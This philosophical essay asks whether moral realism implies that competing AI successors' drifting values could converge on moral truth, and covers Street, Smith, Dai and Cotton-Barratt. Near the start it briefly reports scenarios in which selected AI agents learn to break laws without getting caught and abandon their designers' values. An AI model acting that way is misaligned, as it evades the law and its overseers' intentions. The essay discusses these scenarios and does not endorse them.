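# Moral realism, moral convergence and whether evolving values could track moral truth

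## The question and the ideas it depends on

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral anti-realists deny this. Philosophers have mostly debated the question with humans in mind, asking for instance whether societies that approved of slavery were mistaken. The debate also bears on the long-run future. People's values have changed a good deal over history, and if future agents compete for resources, competition will probably change values further. Such a change could be a loss, a gain or neither, and which it is seems to depend on whether there are moral truths that values could approach.

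In an imaginary case, AI agents run firms. Each agent can make copies of itself that differ from it in small ways, and agents that gain more resources make more copies. At the start, the agents roughly share the values of the people who built them. They keep their word, care about art, and set aside some income for animal welfare. After a thousand rounds of copying, they still keep promises to their equals, but they no longer value art or animal welfare, and they spend nothing on beings that cannot bargain with them. They are content with the change. We will call these agents the successor population.

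The case is invented, but similar ones appear in the literature. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, described a future in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI agents and copy the most successful designs. In that future, agents told not to get caught breaking the law outcompete agents told not to break it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued in a talk that good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that maximise growth and power for their own sake, even after people have solved the technical problem of giving AI the values they intend. The economist Robin Hanson went further in his 2021 essay *On Evolved Values*, predicting that if evolution continues long enough, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants.

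People could disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in the successor population. Someone who thinks that animal suffering matters, and would matter even if every mind in the universe were indifferent to it, will say that the successors no longer recognize a truth. Someone else might reply that the ancestors were wrong and the successors have corrected the mistake. A third person might doubt that either set of values is closer to the truth and conclude that the successors are merely different. The verdict could also be mixed, since the successors might keep promises better than humans ever did but treat animals worse.

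People already disagree about such cases. One contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what people now care about, even if the successors reflected a great deal and did nothing offensive. The opposing view, which the contributor links to Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", holds that a great future has to differ radically from present-day humanity, including in its values.

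### What makes values change

Value drift is change over time in what a population of agents values, from any cause, chosen or not. Biologists use "drift" more narrowly, for change due to chance. Three causes matter for the successor population, and they are easy to confuse because their results can look the same.

Selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. It can change what a population values without changing any agent's mind. Suppose half the agents give a tenth of their income to animals and half give nothing, and the givers make ten copies for every eleven the others make because they are a little poorer. The average gift falls from 5 percent of income to about 4.8 percent after one round. Small advantages compound over many rounds. A variant that starts as one agent in ten thousand and leaves 1 percent more copies per round makes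 up about two-thirds of the population after a thousand rounds. With a 2 percent advantage, it makes up nearly all of it.

Values can also change through reflection, when agents consider facts and arguments and revise what they value, or by chance. Roberta Millstein's *Genetic Drift*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates chance with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not, even though colour plays no part in the draw. Similarly, if the successor population descends from a dozen early agents that happened to dislike art, the loss of art may be due to chance.

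An equation due to George Price helps to keep the causes apart, and it applies to firms or software as well as to genes. Let z be the share of income an agent gives to animals, w the number of copies it makes, and d the difference between its copies' giving and its own. The change in average giving from one round to the next is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·d) / w̄

where a bar or an E marks an average over the population. The covariance term is negative when generous agents leave fewer copies, either because generosity costs them resources (selection) or because they were unlucky (chance). The last term covers whatever happens between an agent and its copies. Reflection enters there, if agents change their minds and pass the new view on, but so do deliberate redesign and any copying errors that lean one way. In practice the causes also interact. An agent whose reflections lead it to expensive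 conclusions about animals will leave fewer copies, so selection can act on the habit of reflecting.

People disagree about how much past value change came from reflection. In an essay on Hanson's views, Carlsmith uses Aristotle, who defended slavery, as a test. If people today could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong by explaining why, then his own values supported abolition. Hanson doubts that reason had much to do with abolition. In conversations paraphrased by the game designer Frank Lantz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson holds that successful cultures spread and that argument is a weak force, while the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects that most people from the past would endorse most modern values after thinking about them. The same test can be applied to the successors by asking whether the original agents, given every fact and argument, would have become indifferent to animals.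 The successors' own satisfaction doesn't settle this because, as Carlsmith points out, agents who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had steered the future away from them.

### When selection operates

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of the conditions for selection. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble others (inheritance), and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring (differential success). Biologists describe differential success as differences in fitness, the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves in a given environment.

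These conditions are less demanding than they look. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argued that variation need not be random, so agents that redesign themselves on purpose can still be subject to selection, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. Inheritance requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations, so copying can be inexact. It makes little difference to the theory whether nature or a breeder does the selecting. The speed of reproduction also matters. If two variants each leave two offspring but one does so twice as fast, the faster one takes over.

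However, meeting the conditions does not guarantee that one variant replaces the others. *Natural Selection*, Peter Gildenhuys's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes populations in which each variant does well when rare, so a stable mixture persists. The uniformity of the successor population is therefore an extra assumption, since selection might instead have left a lasting minority of agents who pay for art.

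Some current AI development already resembles the case. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses inheritance to represent practices such as training a new model from an earlier one, and selection to represent the influence of benchmark scores on funding and deployment. The large difference is that humans will control the copying, at least at first, because they will decide which AI systems receive computing power, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) stresses. While they do, an agent's fitness depends on pleasing them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) identifies a danger that begins with agents selected for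 growing and reproducing independently, as the successors are.

### What realists and anti-realists disagree about

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006), which uses evolution to argue against realism, defines realists as people who believe in evaluative truths that are independent of all our evaluative attitudes (desires, approvals, gut reactions and considered judgements, including the ones we would reach on reflection). This definition separates the two camps more precisely than the phrase "whatever anyone thinks". Such truths can still depend on the attitudes of the person being judged. Hitler's depravity depended partly on what he valued, but for a realist it does not depend on what anyone, Hitler included, thinks of those values.

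Anti-realists can also say that people make moral mistakes. Street gives the example of a view based on reflective equilibrium, the state an agent reaches by adjusting its judgements until they fit one another and the facts. On this view, an agent has a reason to do something if the judgement that it has that reason would survive in that state. Anyone who has not reached it may be badly wrong about their own reasons. The view is still anti-realist, because the truth depends on what the agent's attitudes would be.

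So an anti-realist might well think the successors are mistaken, if their remaining values, properly thought through, would lead them to spend something on animals. The hard case is successors who have thought everything through and still do not care about animals. A realist can say they are missing something, but on the reflective equilibrium view they have no reason to care, however much the rest of us may dislike them for it.

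Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think they are natural facts, with causes and effects, in roughly the way that water is H2O. Non-naturalists think they are facts of another kind, which cause nothing. According to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Metaethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-naturalists must explain how moral properties fit in with familiar natural ones and how anybody could learn about them. He adds that naturalists avoid these problems but have trouble explaining the sense that calling something good says more than any description of its natural features. The difference matters for the successors because facts with effects are at least the kind that competing agents might encounter.

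Some views that sound naturalist and realist fail Street's test. Peter Railton identifies a person's own good with what that person would want to want if fully informed. If Ann, fully informed, would no longer want to want a long life, then a long life is no longer part of her good, so the facts have changed because her attitudes have. Street also rules out tying the word "good" permanently to the attitudes people actually have. Humans could then always truly call the successors' values bad. But the successors could tie their own word to their own attitudes and truly call human values bad, and no independent standard would favour either usage.

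Anti-realism takes several forms, which Richard Joyce surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. Subjectivists think a moral claim reports the speaker's attitudes, so "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". On this view, a human who says cruelty is wrong and a successor who denies it can both be right. Expressivists think the speaker is voicing an attitude rather than reporting anything. A. J. Ayer compared "stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to state facts but none of them is true, much as atheists think about claims that God exists. Constructivists think there are moral truths, but that these depend on what follows from a practical standpoint or on what agents would agree to.

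In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon proposes an old view related to the agreement version, that justice is a convention people adopt because each of them is safer under it. Agents who can help or harm one another have every reason to join such a convention, but no obvious reason to extend it to animals, which have nothing to offer. If morality is a convention of this kind, the successors may, uncomfortably, have understood it perfectly. Sayre-McCord explains the standard worry about this view in his encyclopedia entry: a convention seems to deserve obedience only if it is already just or reasonable by some other measure.

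Sayre-McCord defines moral realism more broadly than Street does. He counts as a realist anyone who thinks that moral judgements can be true and often are, which includes many subjectivists and constructivists. Joyce calls this position minimal realism and the stricter one robust realism. Only robust realism offers a standard that would still hold if everybody's attitudes changed completely, as they might in the successor population.

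### Agreeing on what is true and agreeing on what wins

Convergence means that agents with different starting points come to share moral beliefs, or come to share values that move them to act. Either can happen without the other. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes an optimistic scenario of "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power reach the right view of what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. The successors might reach the right view without the motivation. For example, they could all come to believe that neglecting animals is wrong and still spend nothing on helping them. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether this is psychologically possible. Internalists say that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, and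 externalists deny this.

Agreement also has causes other than truth. One is usefulness, which is also why eyes evolved independently in several branches of life. Forethought observes that people with very different moral outlooks agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both help with almost any goal. That agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both. Pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against plural marriage under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their beliefs moved towards those of their neighbours in large part because the neighbours had more power.

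Lo and Zhao prove a related result for AI agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation measures the wrong thing, testing more variants makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection may eventually correct the error, but in that model the right behaviour is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, so a population could meet that standard exactly and still be morally wrong about animals.

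### Two inferences

One common argument for optimism about value drift starts from moral realism. If there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, present-day humans have probably not found them all, so some departures from present values would be improvements, and value drift could be benign. This shows only that improvement is possible, since realism equally allows that the successors have become monstrous. To show that improvement is likely, a realist needs some reason to think that the process changing the successors' values also raises their moral accuracy, meaning how closely their moral beliefs match the moral truth. The most direct reason would be tracking, in which variants spread because their moral beliefs are true. But in the successor population, variants spread because they gather resources, and it would take further argument to connect gathering resources with having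 true moral beliefs.

The other inference, from anti-realism to alarm about changing values, overlooks the views about change that people already hold. It assumes that without independent moral truths, people can judge a change only by their present values, and that any departure from those values is a loss by that standard. Lantz paraphrases the AI researcher Katja Grace's version of the underlying thought as the claim that whatever you value, you have a reason to preserve. But present values can favor some departures. Carlsmith thinks that caring about the future gives people a reason to influence its values, yet he wants to leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection. Hanson, also in Lantz's paraphrase, asks why our descendants should not choose what they become, as we do. Anyone who is sympathetic to that question has present values that some departures would satisfy.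 For an error theorist, the claim that the successors are morally worse than their ancestors is no truer than the claim that they are better.

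## Does moral realism imply that rational agents would agree?

Some optimists about value drift expect intelligent agents to discover the moral truth eventually, whatever values they start with, much as they would discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If they are right, it hardly matters how competition changes the successor population's values along the way. For example, if animals matter, enough thinking will bring the successors back to caring about them. Forethought found this optimism surprisingly common among people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise*. These readers thought that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about.

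In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) takes a more cautious view when discussing AI safety. She thinks that if moral realism is true, an AI could come to share human values by discovering the same moral values for itself, which she calls "natural alignment". But she warns against relying on this.

The inference from realism to agreement has five steps:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
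2. Any rational agent is able to reach them.
3. Agents reflect for long enough, and well enough, to do so.
4. Agents come to believe what the reasons they have found support.
5. Agents are motivated to act on those beliefs.

Moral realism is only the first of these claims. Someone who was certain of it, and who gave each of the other four an 80 percent chance if the ones before it held, should give the conclusion about a 41 percent chance.

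### From truth to agreement

If moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, people might never discover them by reflection. Similarly, the number of tyrannosaurs that ever lived was either even or odd, but nobody can work out which just by thinking. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, notes that most realists also think people can know some moral truths, but he does not consider this essential to realism.

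In physics, observation resolves many disagreements. If two teams disagree about an alloy's melting point, they can heat some, and the thermometer reading will not depend on what either team expected. Hassan draws on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence. Scientists usually agree about what further evidence would settle the matter. In ethics, people use thought experiments, analogies and attempts to imagine another's position, but they disagree about how much each of these should count. The successors and their ancestors might agree on every fact about what animals feel and still disagree about whether those feelings are a reason to spend money.

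The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives several realist replies. One is that scientists interpret what they observe in the light of theories they already hold. They adjust particular judgements and general principles until the two fit, and careful moral thinkers do the same. This describes both activities fairly, but scientists keep receiving new observations that they did not choose. Moral thinkers mostly work with judgements they already have, so two people who start with different judgements could each reach a consistent system and have no reason to revise it.

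Another reply is that ethics resembles mathematics, where people make discoveries without experiments. But mathematicians largely agree about what follows from given axioms, whereas moral disputes are often about the starting points. The encyclopedia entry mentions some principles that nearly everyone might accept, such as that one ought to treat people with respect, but adds that they are too abstract to justify the full range of moral claims. The successors, for example, could accept the principle about respect and still deny that animals are people.

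Time for reflection may be less of a problem. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* collects proposals that humanity should pause to work out what is valuable before it makes irreversible decisions, with suggested lengths from centuries to a million years. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each millions of years long. But more reflection produces agreement only if something leads people toward the same views. Forethought compares people to walkers who leave the same spot on slightly different bearings and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People today may agree as much as they do partly because they have not yet reflected for very long.

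People may also refuse to reflect with an open mind. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and the owners of superintelligent advisers might do the same. Even an adviser with a sound argument may fail to persuade. Forethought gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not convince them now. Finally, whether people who accept a moral claim would be motivated to act on it depends partly on whether internalists or externalists are right.

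Even if every step holds, the AI may not agree with humans in the way Sekatskaya has in mind. As she says, experts still disagree about whether people may lie for a greater good or sell their organs, and no list of values would satisfy all of them. An AI that discovered the moral truth would therefore disagree with many people, and would share human values only to the extent that humans had made the same discoveries.

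*Dialogue* makes a bolder claim. It is a conversation about whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that many kinds of mind would form because it fits the world. Its opening thesis is that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. But these models all learned from human writing, so their agreement with people and one another has an obvious explanation that does not involve moral truth.

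### Smith's condition and the coherent Caligula

The philosopher Michael Smith, whose 1994 work Hassan discusses, builds agreement into the idea of a moral truth. His account concerns normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action, as opposed to whatever moves someone to do it. On his view, what a person has reason to do depends on what they would want for their actual situation if they were fully rational, which means fully informed and with desires that fit together. He holds that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would want the same thing for that situation.

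For Smith, then, moral truth leads almost directly to agreement. But it is unclear whether he is a realist in the relevant sense. Hassan treats him as one, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him with the constructivists. The encyclopedia seems right by Street's strict definition, because Smith's moral truths depend on what agents would want after ideal reflection. Smith derives convergence from his account of reasons, so a realist who rejects that account cannot rely on his argument for convergence.

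Street's ideally coherent Caligula, a character she takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a hard case for Smith. He wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly, and has no conflicting aims. Learning more about his victims' pain would not deter him, because he wants them to feel it.

Smith could reply that no such person is possible, since a fully rational Caligula would see that his desire is arbitrary and lose it. It is hard to see why he would. If rationality means having desires that fit together, a man with one overriding aim is more rational than most people, whose desires often conflict. If Caligula is possible, fully rational agents would not all agree, and Smith has to accept that nobody has normative reasons, not even the people trying to rescue the victims. A robust realist can still say that Caligula is wrong, but must then admit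 that a perfectly coherent agent might never discover this. Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people, given what he values, though others have reason to stop him, given their own values.

Much of the dispute depends on what "rational" means. Some realists would say that Caligula is irrational, however coherent he is, because he fails to respond to a reason that is plainly there. In that sense, rational agents agree about morality by definition. But we would then need to know whether the successors, shaped by competition, will be rational in this demanding sense, which is the same as asking whether they will find the moral truth. Competition might well favour cleverness and consistency, but those would not be enough to make them rational in this sense.

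The successors are less exotic than Caligula because they are indifferent to animal suffering rather than in favor of it. Reflection could change their minds only if it could start from something they already value. Suppose they keep promises to their equals because they think wrecking another being's plans matters in itself. They would then have to explain why hurting an animal does not matter. If they keep promises only because their equals can retaliate, they can ignore animals without inconsistency.

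### The argument from disagreement

Many anti-realists argue that if there were moral truths, people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts would agree on most moral questions. They think such people would still disagree about many of them, and conclude that there are no moral truths of the kind realists believe in.

Hassan calls a disagreement fundamental if it would persist under those conditions, and the Convergence Thesis is his name for the claim that fundamental disagreements would show realism to be false. A single lasting dispute would not be enough. If people disagreed only about whether to give 20 or 30 percent of their salary to charity, realists would have little to worry about.

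The first premise of the argument from disagreement is the optimist's inference from realism to agreement. Anyone who rejects that inference because some moral truths may be out of reach for some rational agents should also reject the argument. Most of the philosophers Hassan lists accept the Convergence Thesis, but he cites Sarah McGrath as denying it.

A more modest version concerns only what best explains the disagreements we see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two anti-realist explanations. Expressivists, whom it calls non-cognitivists, say that people who disagree about morality are expressing different attitudes, so there is no fact for them to agree on. Error theorists compare moral claims to claims about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning. Since phlogiston did not exist, there was nothing to guide the chemists' arguments about it.

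Realists answer that other explanations of moral disagreement are at least as good. Some disputes are really about non-moral facts, as when two people disagree about euthanasia because they expect different consequences from legalising it. In others, people use the same words for different things, or their emotions and interests distort their judgement. These replies have some force, but they defend realism by citing obstacles to agreement that may never go away. The successors have a strong financial interest in believing that they owe animals nothing. If interests explain why humans have failed to agree, a realist should expect the successors to have the same trouble, perhaps more.

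Even if disagreement would count against realism, agreement would not necessarily count in its favour. Bernard Williams, whom Hassan quotes, thought that people might well come to share an ethical outlook, but that it matters why they agree. Scientists can converge because their inquiry has been guided by how things are, and Williams did not think that this could explain convergence in ethics.

Agreement also has other causes. In an experiment from the 1930s that Hassan describes, Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. Each person at first saw a different movement. When they had to describe the movement to the group, their answers became more similar, probably because nobody wanted to stand out. People may also value agreement for its own sake. For example, a football team needs to agree on a shirt colour, but it makes little difference which one.

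Hassan thinks that pressures of this sort cannot explain widespread agreement in science, partly because scientists try to challenge accepted ideas. That seems to overstate their independence a little, since scientists can worry about their colleagues' opinions as much as anyone else. The better reason to trust their agreement is that even a theory accepted out of conformity must still fit new measurements. If the successors all came to hold the same moral view, we would want to know whether anything comparable had tested it. They might have settled on it simply because shared standards make it easier for firms to trade.

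### Six possibilities

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai asks more directly what different views about morality would lead us to expect from intelligent beings throughout the universe and beyond. Dai finds all six possibilities below plausible. The labels are Dai's, and the last four possibilities are anti-realist in the usual broad sense.

| Label | What would be the case | What intelligent beings would agree on |
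|---|---|---|
| Realist and internalist | There are facts about what everyone should prefer, and species that build very large civilisations tend to discover them | Most would have similar preferences |
| Realist and externalist | There are such facts, but the part of the mind that discovers them and cares about them does not have full control | Most would share some moral values and also keep aims of their own |
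| Relativist | There are facts only about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences | The right method, but not its results |
| Subjectivist | There are no facts of either kind, but each individual's reflection settles on one answer | No particular values, though each individual would have a stable answer |
| Moral anti-realist | One individual's reflection could end in many different places | What is rational, but no values, even between versions of the same person |
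| Normative anti-realist | There are no facts even about what is rational | Nothing, including how to make decisions |

Both realist possibilities on Dai's list include wide agreement, partly because Dai reserves the phrase "moral facts" for facts that most intelligent beings can discover and find at least somewhat motivating. This definition already assumes several steps of the optimist's inference from realism to agreement, so the agreement supports the optimist less than it may seem to. The list also leaves out the realist view that moral truths exist but most intelligent beings will miss them.

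According to Dai, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly says that there are facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover those facts and be moved by them. Dai finds this a strange way of speaking and classifies the view as relativism or subjectivism. However we classify it, the view gives no reason to expect that the successors would eventually agree.

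The possibility that Dai labels moral anti-realist raises a problem even for a single person. In Dai's illustration, the conclusions a person finally reaches through reflection might depend on whether they drank a cup of coffee first, or on the order in which they encountered philosophical arguments. Street's example of an anti-realist view ties a person's reasons to the judgements that would survive in reflective equilibrium. If a person could reach several such equilibria, the view gives no single answer about what reasons they have. It would also be unclear what the successors' ancestors "really" valued, and so whether the successors had departed from it.

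### Agreement without realism

Whether agents would agree is a separate question from whether their agreement would be true. In one example from *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a realist and a follower of Kant who rejects realism both expect all humans to reach the same moral ideals after a certain kind of reflection. They disagree only about whether to call the result the truth. In another, a realist and a follower of Hume both expect human values to stay hopelessly divided, but the realist thinks one set of them is correct.

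Owen Cotton-Barratt has defended convergence without committing himself to realism. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) recommends his 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post among its readings on moral truth. His convergent morality thesis is that a fair-sized fraction of all possible minds, including humans, would end up wanting approximately the same things after ideal reflection. He gives this a probability of about 75 percent, up from 60 percent in a draft two years earlier, but says the figure is not robust.

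His evidence comes mainly from how moral thinking feels among humans. People who reflect often reach conclusions through arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. When clever people have thought about a question for a long time, he moves towards their views more than they would move towards his. If he had to give someone control of the universe, he would care less about their current moral opinions than about whether they would seriously try to find out what is right. All this seems to him truer of ethics than of aesthetics, though less secure than in mathematics.

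These observations are some evidence that reflection brings humans closer to agreement. They are weaker evidence about other minds, because humans share much of their biology and culture and tend to copy one another. Cotton-Barratt considers the possibility that only part of morality is open to reasoning. He imagines one society that values paperclips above all and another that values staples. Both would probably work out that they should forbid stealing, because a society without theft makes more of whatever it wants. But no argument would ever change what either society values most. The successors fit this pattern worryingly well, since they kept the useful norm about promises and lost their concern for animals.

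He thinks human morality has by now gone beyond the goal of making more humans, which shaped much of it. If that is right, he sees three places where human reflection might lead:

- Each person ends up with significantly different values (40 percent).
- Many people converge, but on something peculiar to humans (15 percent).
- People converge on something more universal, which some alien minds would reach too (45 percent).

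He gives the middle outcome the lowest probability because it would require human minds to be unusually close to one another compared with how far they are from other minds. One might object that they are, since all humans share fairly recent ancestors.

The 45 percent for universal convergence is well below his 75 percent for the thesis as a whole. Part of the difference presumably comes from another route he considers, in which minds that reflect differently arrive at common aims through a very large bargain. Critics have said that agents who need a bargain have failed to converge. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he answers that he is not sure there is a clean line between convergence and trade. There is at least one practical difference, which is that an agent that had made a bargain would go back to its old aims if the bargain collapsed, while an agent that had changed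 its mind would not.

Cotton-Barratt thinks convergence would make morality more objective than a matter of taste, though he doesn't think it would prove realism. Someone who hears a good moral argument feels that they were mistaken before, as they would after correcting an error in arithmetic, while someone who learns to like avocado doesn't feel that they were wrong to dislike it. A commenter replied that this is still anti-realism, because an electron's charge does not depend on what any group of experts or aliens would conclude. The commenter is right by the strict definition of realism, but whether the view counts as realism makes no difference to predicting what the successors will value.

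### Too many free parameters

In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less hopeful about agreement if moral realism is false. They discuss widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, which is demanding even under the reasonably good conditions they assume, where no early, irreversible decision rules out the best futures. It requires people to be motivated to promote the good, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty, but would carry on exactly as before after learning that something else mattered more, lacks this motivation.

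On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if I prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everybody comes to share my present preferences. This will not happen, since everyone else can say the same about theirs. More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what people would prefer after ideal reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such reflection would lead people to different preferences, because ethics has too many free parameters, meaning questions that neither the facts nor consistency can settle.

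They imagine two people who have fully converged on classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness. The two still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. If anti-realism is true, nothing in the experiences fixes how valuable they are, so the two people are very unlikely to make the same choice from such an enormous number of possibilities.

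People who are not utilitarians must also decide whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade off different goods, and whether the value of a good diminishes as there is more of it. When they reflect, people can differ over how to resolve conflicts between their desires, how much weight to give intuition versus simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. An objectively correct way of reflecting would solve the problem. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that ethics has objectively correct answers, and it would be odd to make an exception for how to reflect.

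Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. If two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of twenty independent questions, they have about a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all of them. The true figure would probably be higher, since people who agree about one part of ethics often agree about others.

If moral realism is true, each of these questions has a right answer, but agents still have to find it, so realism alone does not guarantee agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared and accurate moral beliefs are more likely if realism is true. They also suspect that the correct view would strike most people as very weird, which would make it harder to act on.

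Their argument also depends on how much agreement a good future requires. They believe that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, and that a future just outside that range loses nearly all of it. Someone who doubts this can accept that ethics is full of free parameters without worrying much. Two agents who disagree about whether a pig's pain counts for a half or a third as much as a person's would both object to successors who spend nothing on animals. Such rough agreement could survive many small differences, but not if some coherent starting points, perhaps including the successors', led to giving a pig's pain no weight at all.

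## The evolutionary debunking argument

When agents reflect on what matters, they start from judgements they already hold. In humans, some of these judgements probably came from natural selection, which favours judgements that help people leave descendants. Those are not obviously the correct ones. Street thinks this is a serious problem for moral realists.

Her argument is the best-known debunking argument, meaning an argument that the causes of a belief give no reason to think it true. Someone who believes their train leaves at nine, and then realises they only dreamt it, should stop relying on the belief. The train may still leave at nine, but the dream is no evidence that it does.

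### What selection did to human values

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. She compares some very common judgements with their reversals:

| Common judgement | Reversal |
|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| If something would help my family, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
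| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers |
| If someone treats me well, I have a reason to treat them well | I have a reason to harm them |
| Altruists deserve admiration and rewards | Altruists deserve dislike and punishment |
| People who do deliberate harm deserve shunning or punishment | They deserve company and rewards |

People could in principle hold the judgements on the right, but hardly anyone does, and evolution offers an explanation. Creatures that saw danger to themselves as a reason to go ahead would have tended to die before reproducing. Kin selection explains the tendency to help relatives. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule: selection favours helping a relative when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely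 the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so a tendency to help a sister can spread if she gains more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. Returning favours and shunning cheats can be advantageous even among strangers, because cooperation lasts longer when people do both.

Street also points to chimpanzees, which seem to feel some pull towards helping others that have groomed them, shared food with them or supported their position in the group. She takes this as a sign that human judgements developed from much older tendencies.

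Street thinks selection acted on basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective feelings that a situation calls for some response. She does not think people genetically inherit full judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". People later became able to put these feelings into words and to question them. Culture and reflection can take people a long way from the original tendencies, but Street thinks that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been too. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel called on to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

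### The realist's two options

A realist has to say how selection is related to the independent truths. If there is no relation, Street says, forming values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. She concludes that most of our evaluative judgements would probably be false, because so many values are possible. A realist might hope that reflection has corrected the errors, but Street replies that people can only test their judgements against other judgements with the same origin.

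The realist can instead say that selection's influence on our values is related to the evaluative truths. The most obvious way to do so is the tracking account, on which our ancestors left more descendants because they grasped those truths. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. If he is right, there is some hope that the successor population would track evaluative truths too, because an ability that helped our ancestors might also help competing firms.

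Street prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. Selection has given living things many mechanisms that link a circumstance to a useful response. A hand jerks back from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap closes on an insect. The judgement that favours deserve a return similarly links being helped to helping back. People who made that link did better than those who did not, whether or not favours really deserve a return.

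On both accounts, the judgement "I should care for my children" spread because it helped people leave descendants. On the tracking account, it helped because it was true and people gained from knowing the truth, whereas on the adaptive link account, it helped because it led people to look after their children. Street treats the two as competing scientific hypotheses and prefers the adaptive link account for three reasons.

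One reason to prefer the adaptive link account is parsimony. It needs only judgements, behaviour and offspring, while the tracking account also needs independent evaluative truths. This reason is fairly weak by itself, because realists already believe in those truths for other reasons. But they must now also use those truths to explain why some of our ancestors had more children than others.

Her second ground is clarity. It is easy to see why noticing a predator helps an animal survive, since an animal that doesn't may get eaten. The explanation has to mention the predator, which is why Street's argument does not threaten our beliefs about predators, fires and cliffs. But the truth that people ought to care for their children can't injure or kill someone who fails to notice it. Nor is it always useful to know more truths. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency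 electromagnetic waves, and growing the organs to do so would use energy. The contrast with predators is sharpest if moral facts cause nothing, as non-naturalists believe. Naturalists still have to say which natural facts are the moral ones and why noticing them helped survival.

The third ground, explanatory reach, seems to me the strongest. The adaptive link account explains why people make these judgements rather than others. It explains why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since screaming at purple things is useless. It also explains a judgement that many people now reject, that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group, since favouring the group directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. Under the tracking account, we can only call a judgement true or false, which leaves the bias against outsiders unexplained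 unless outsiders really do matter less.

The adaptive link account also has gaps. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), another set of lecture notes, points out that it assumes a strong form of internalism, on which evaluative judgements motivate people enough to change what they do. Some judgements, such as the judgement that an act is permitted but not required, do not seem to motivate people in any particular way. It is also unclear why people evolved to make judgements at all, when urges alone might have been enough. Street suggests that judgements are more flexible than urges.

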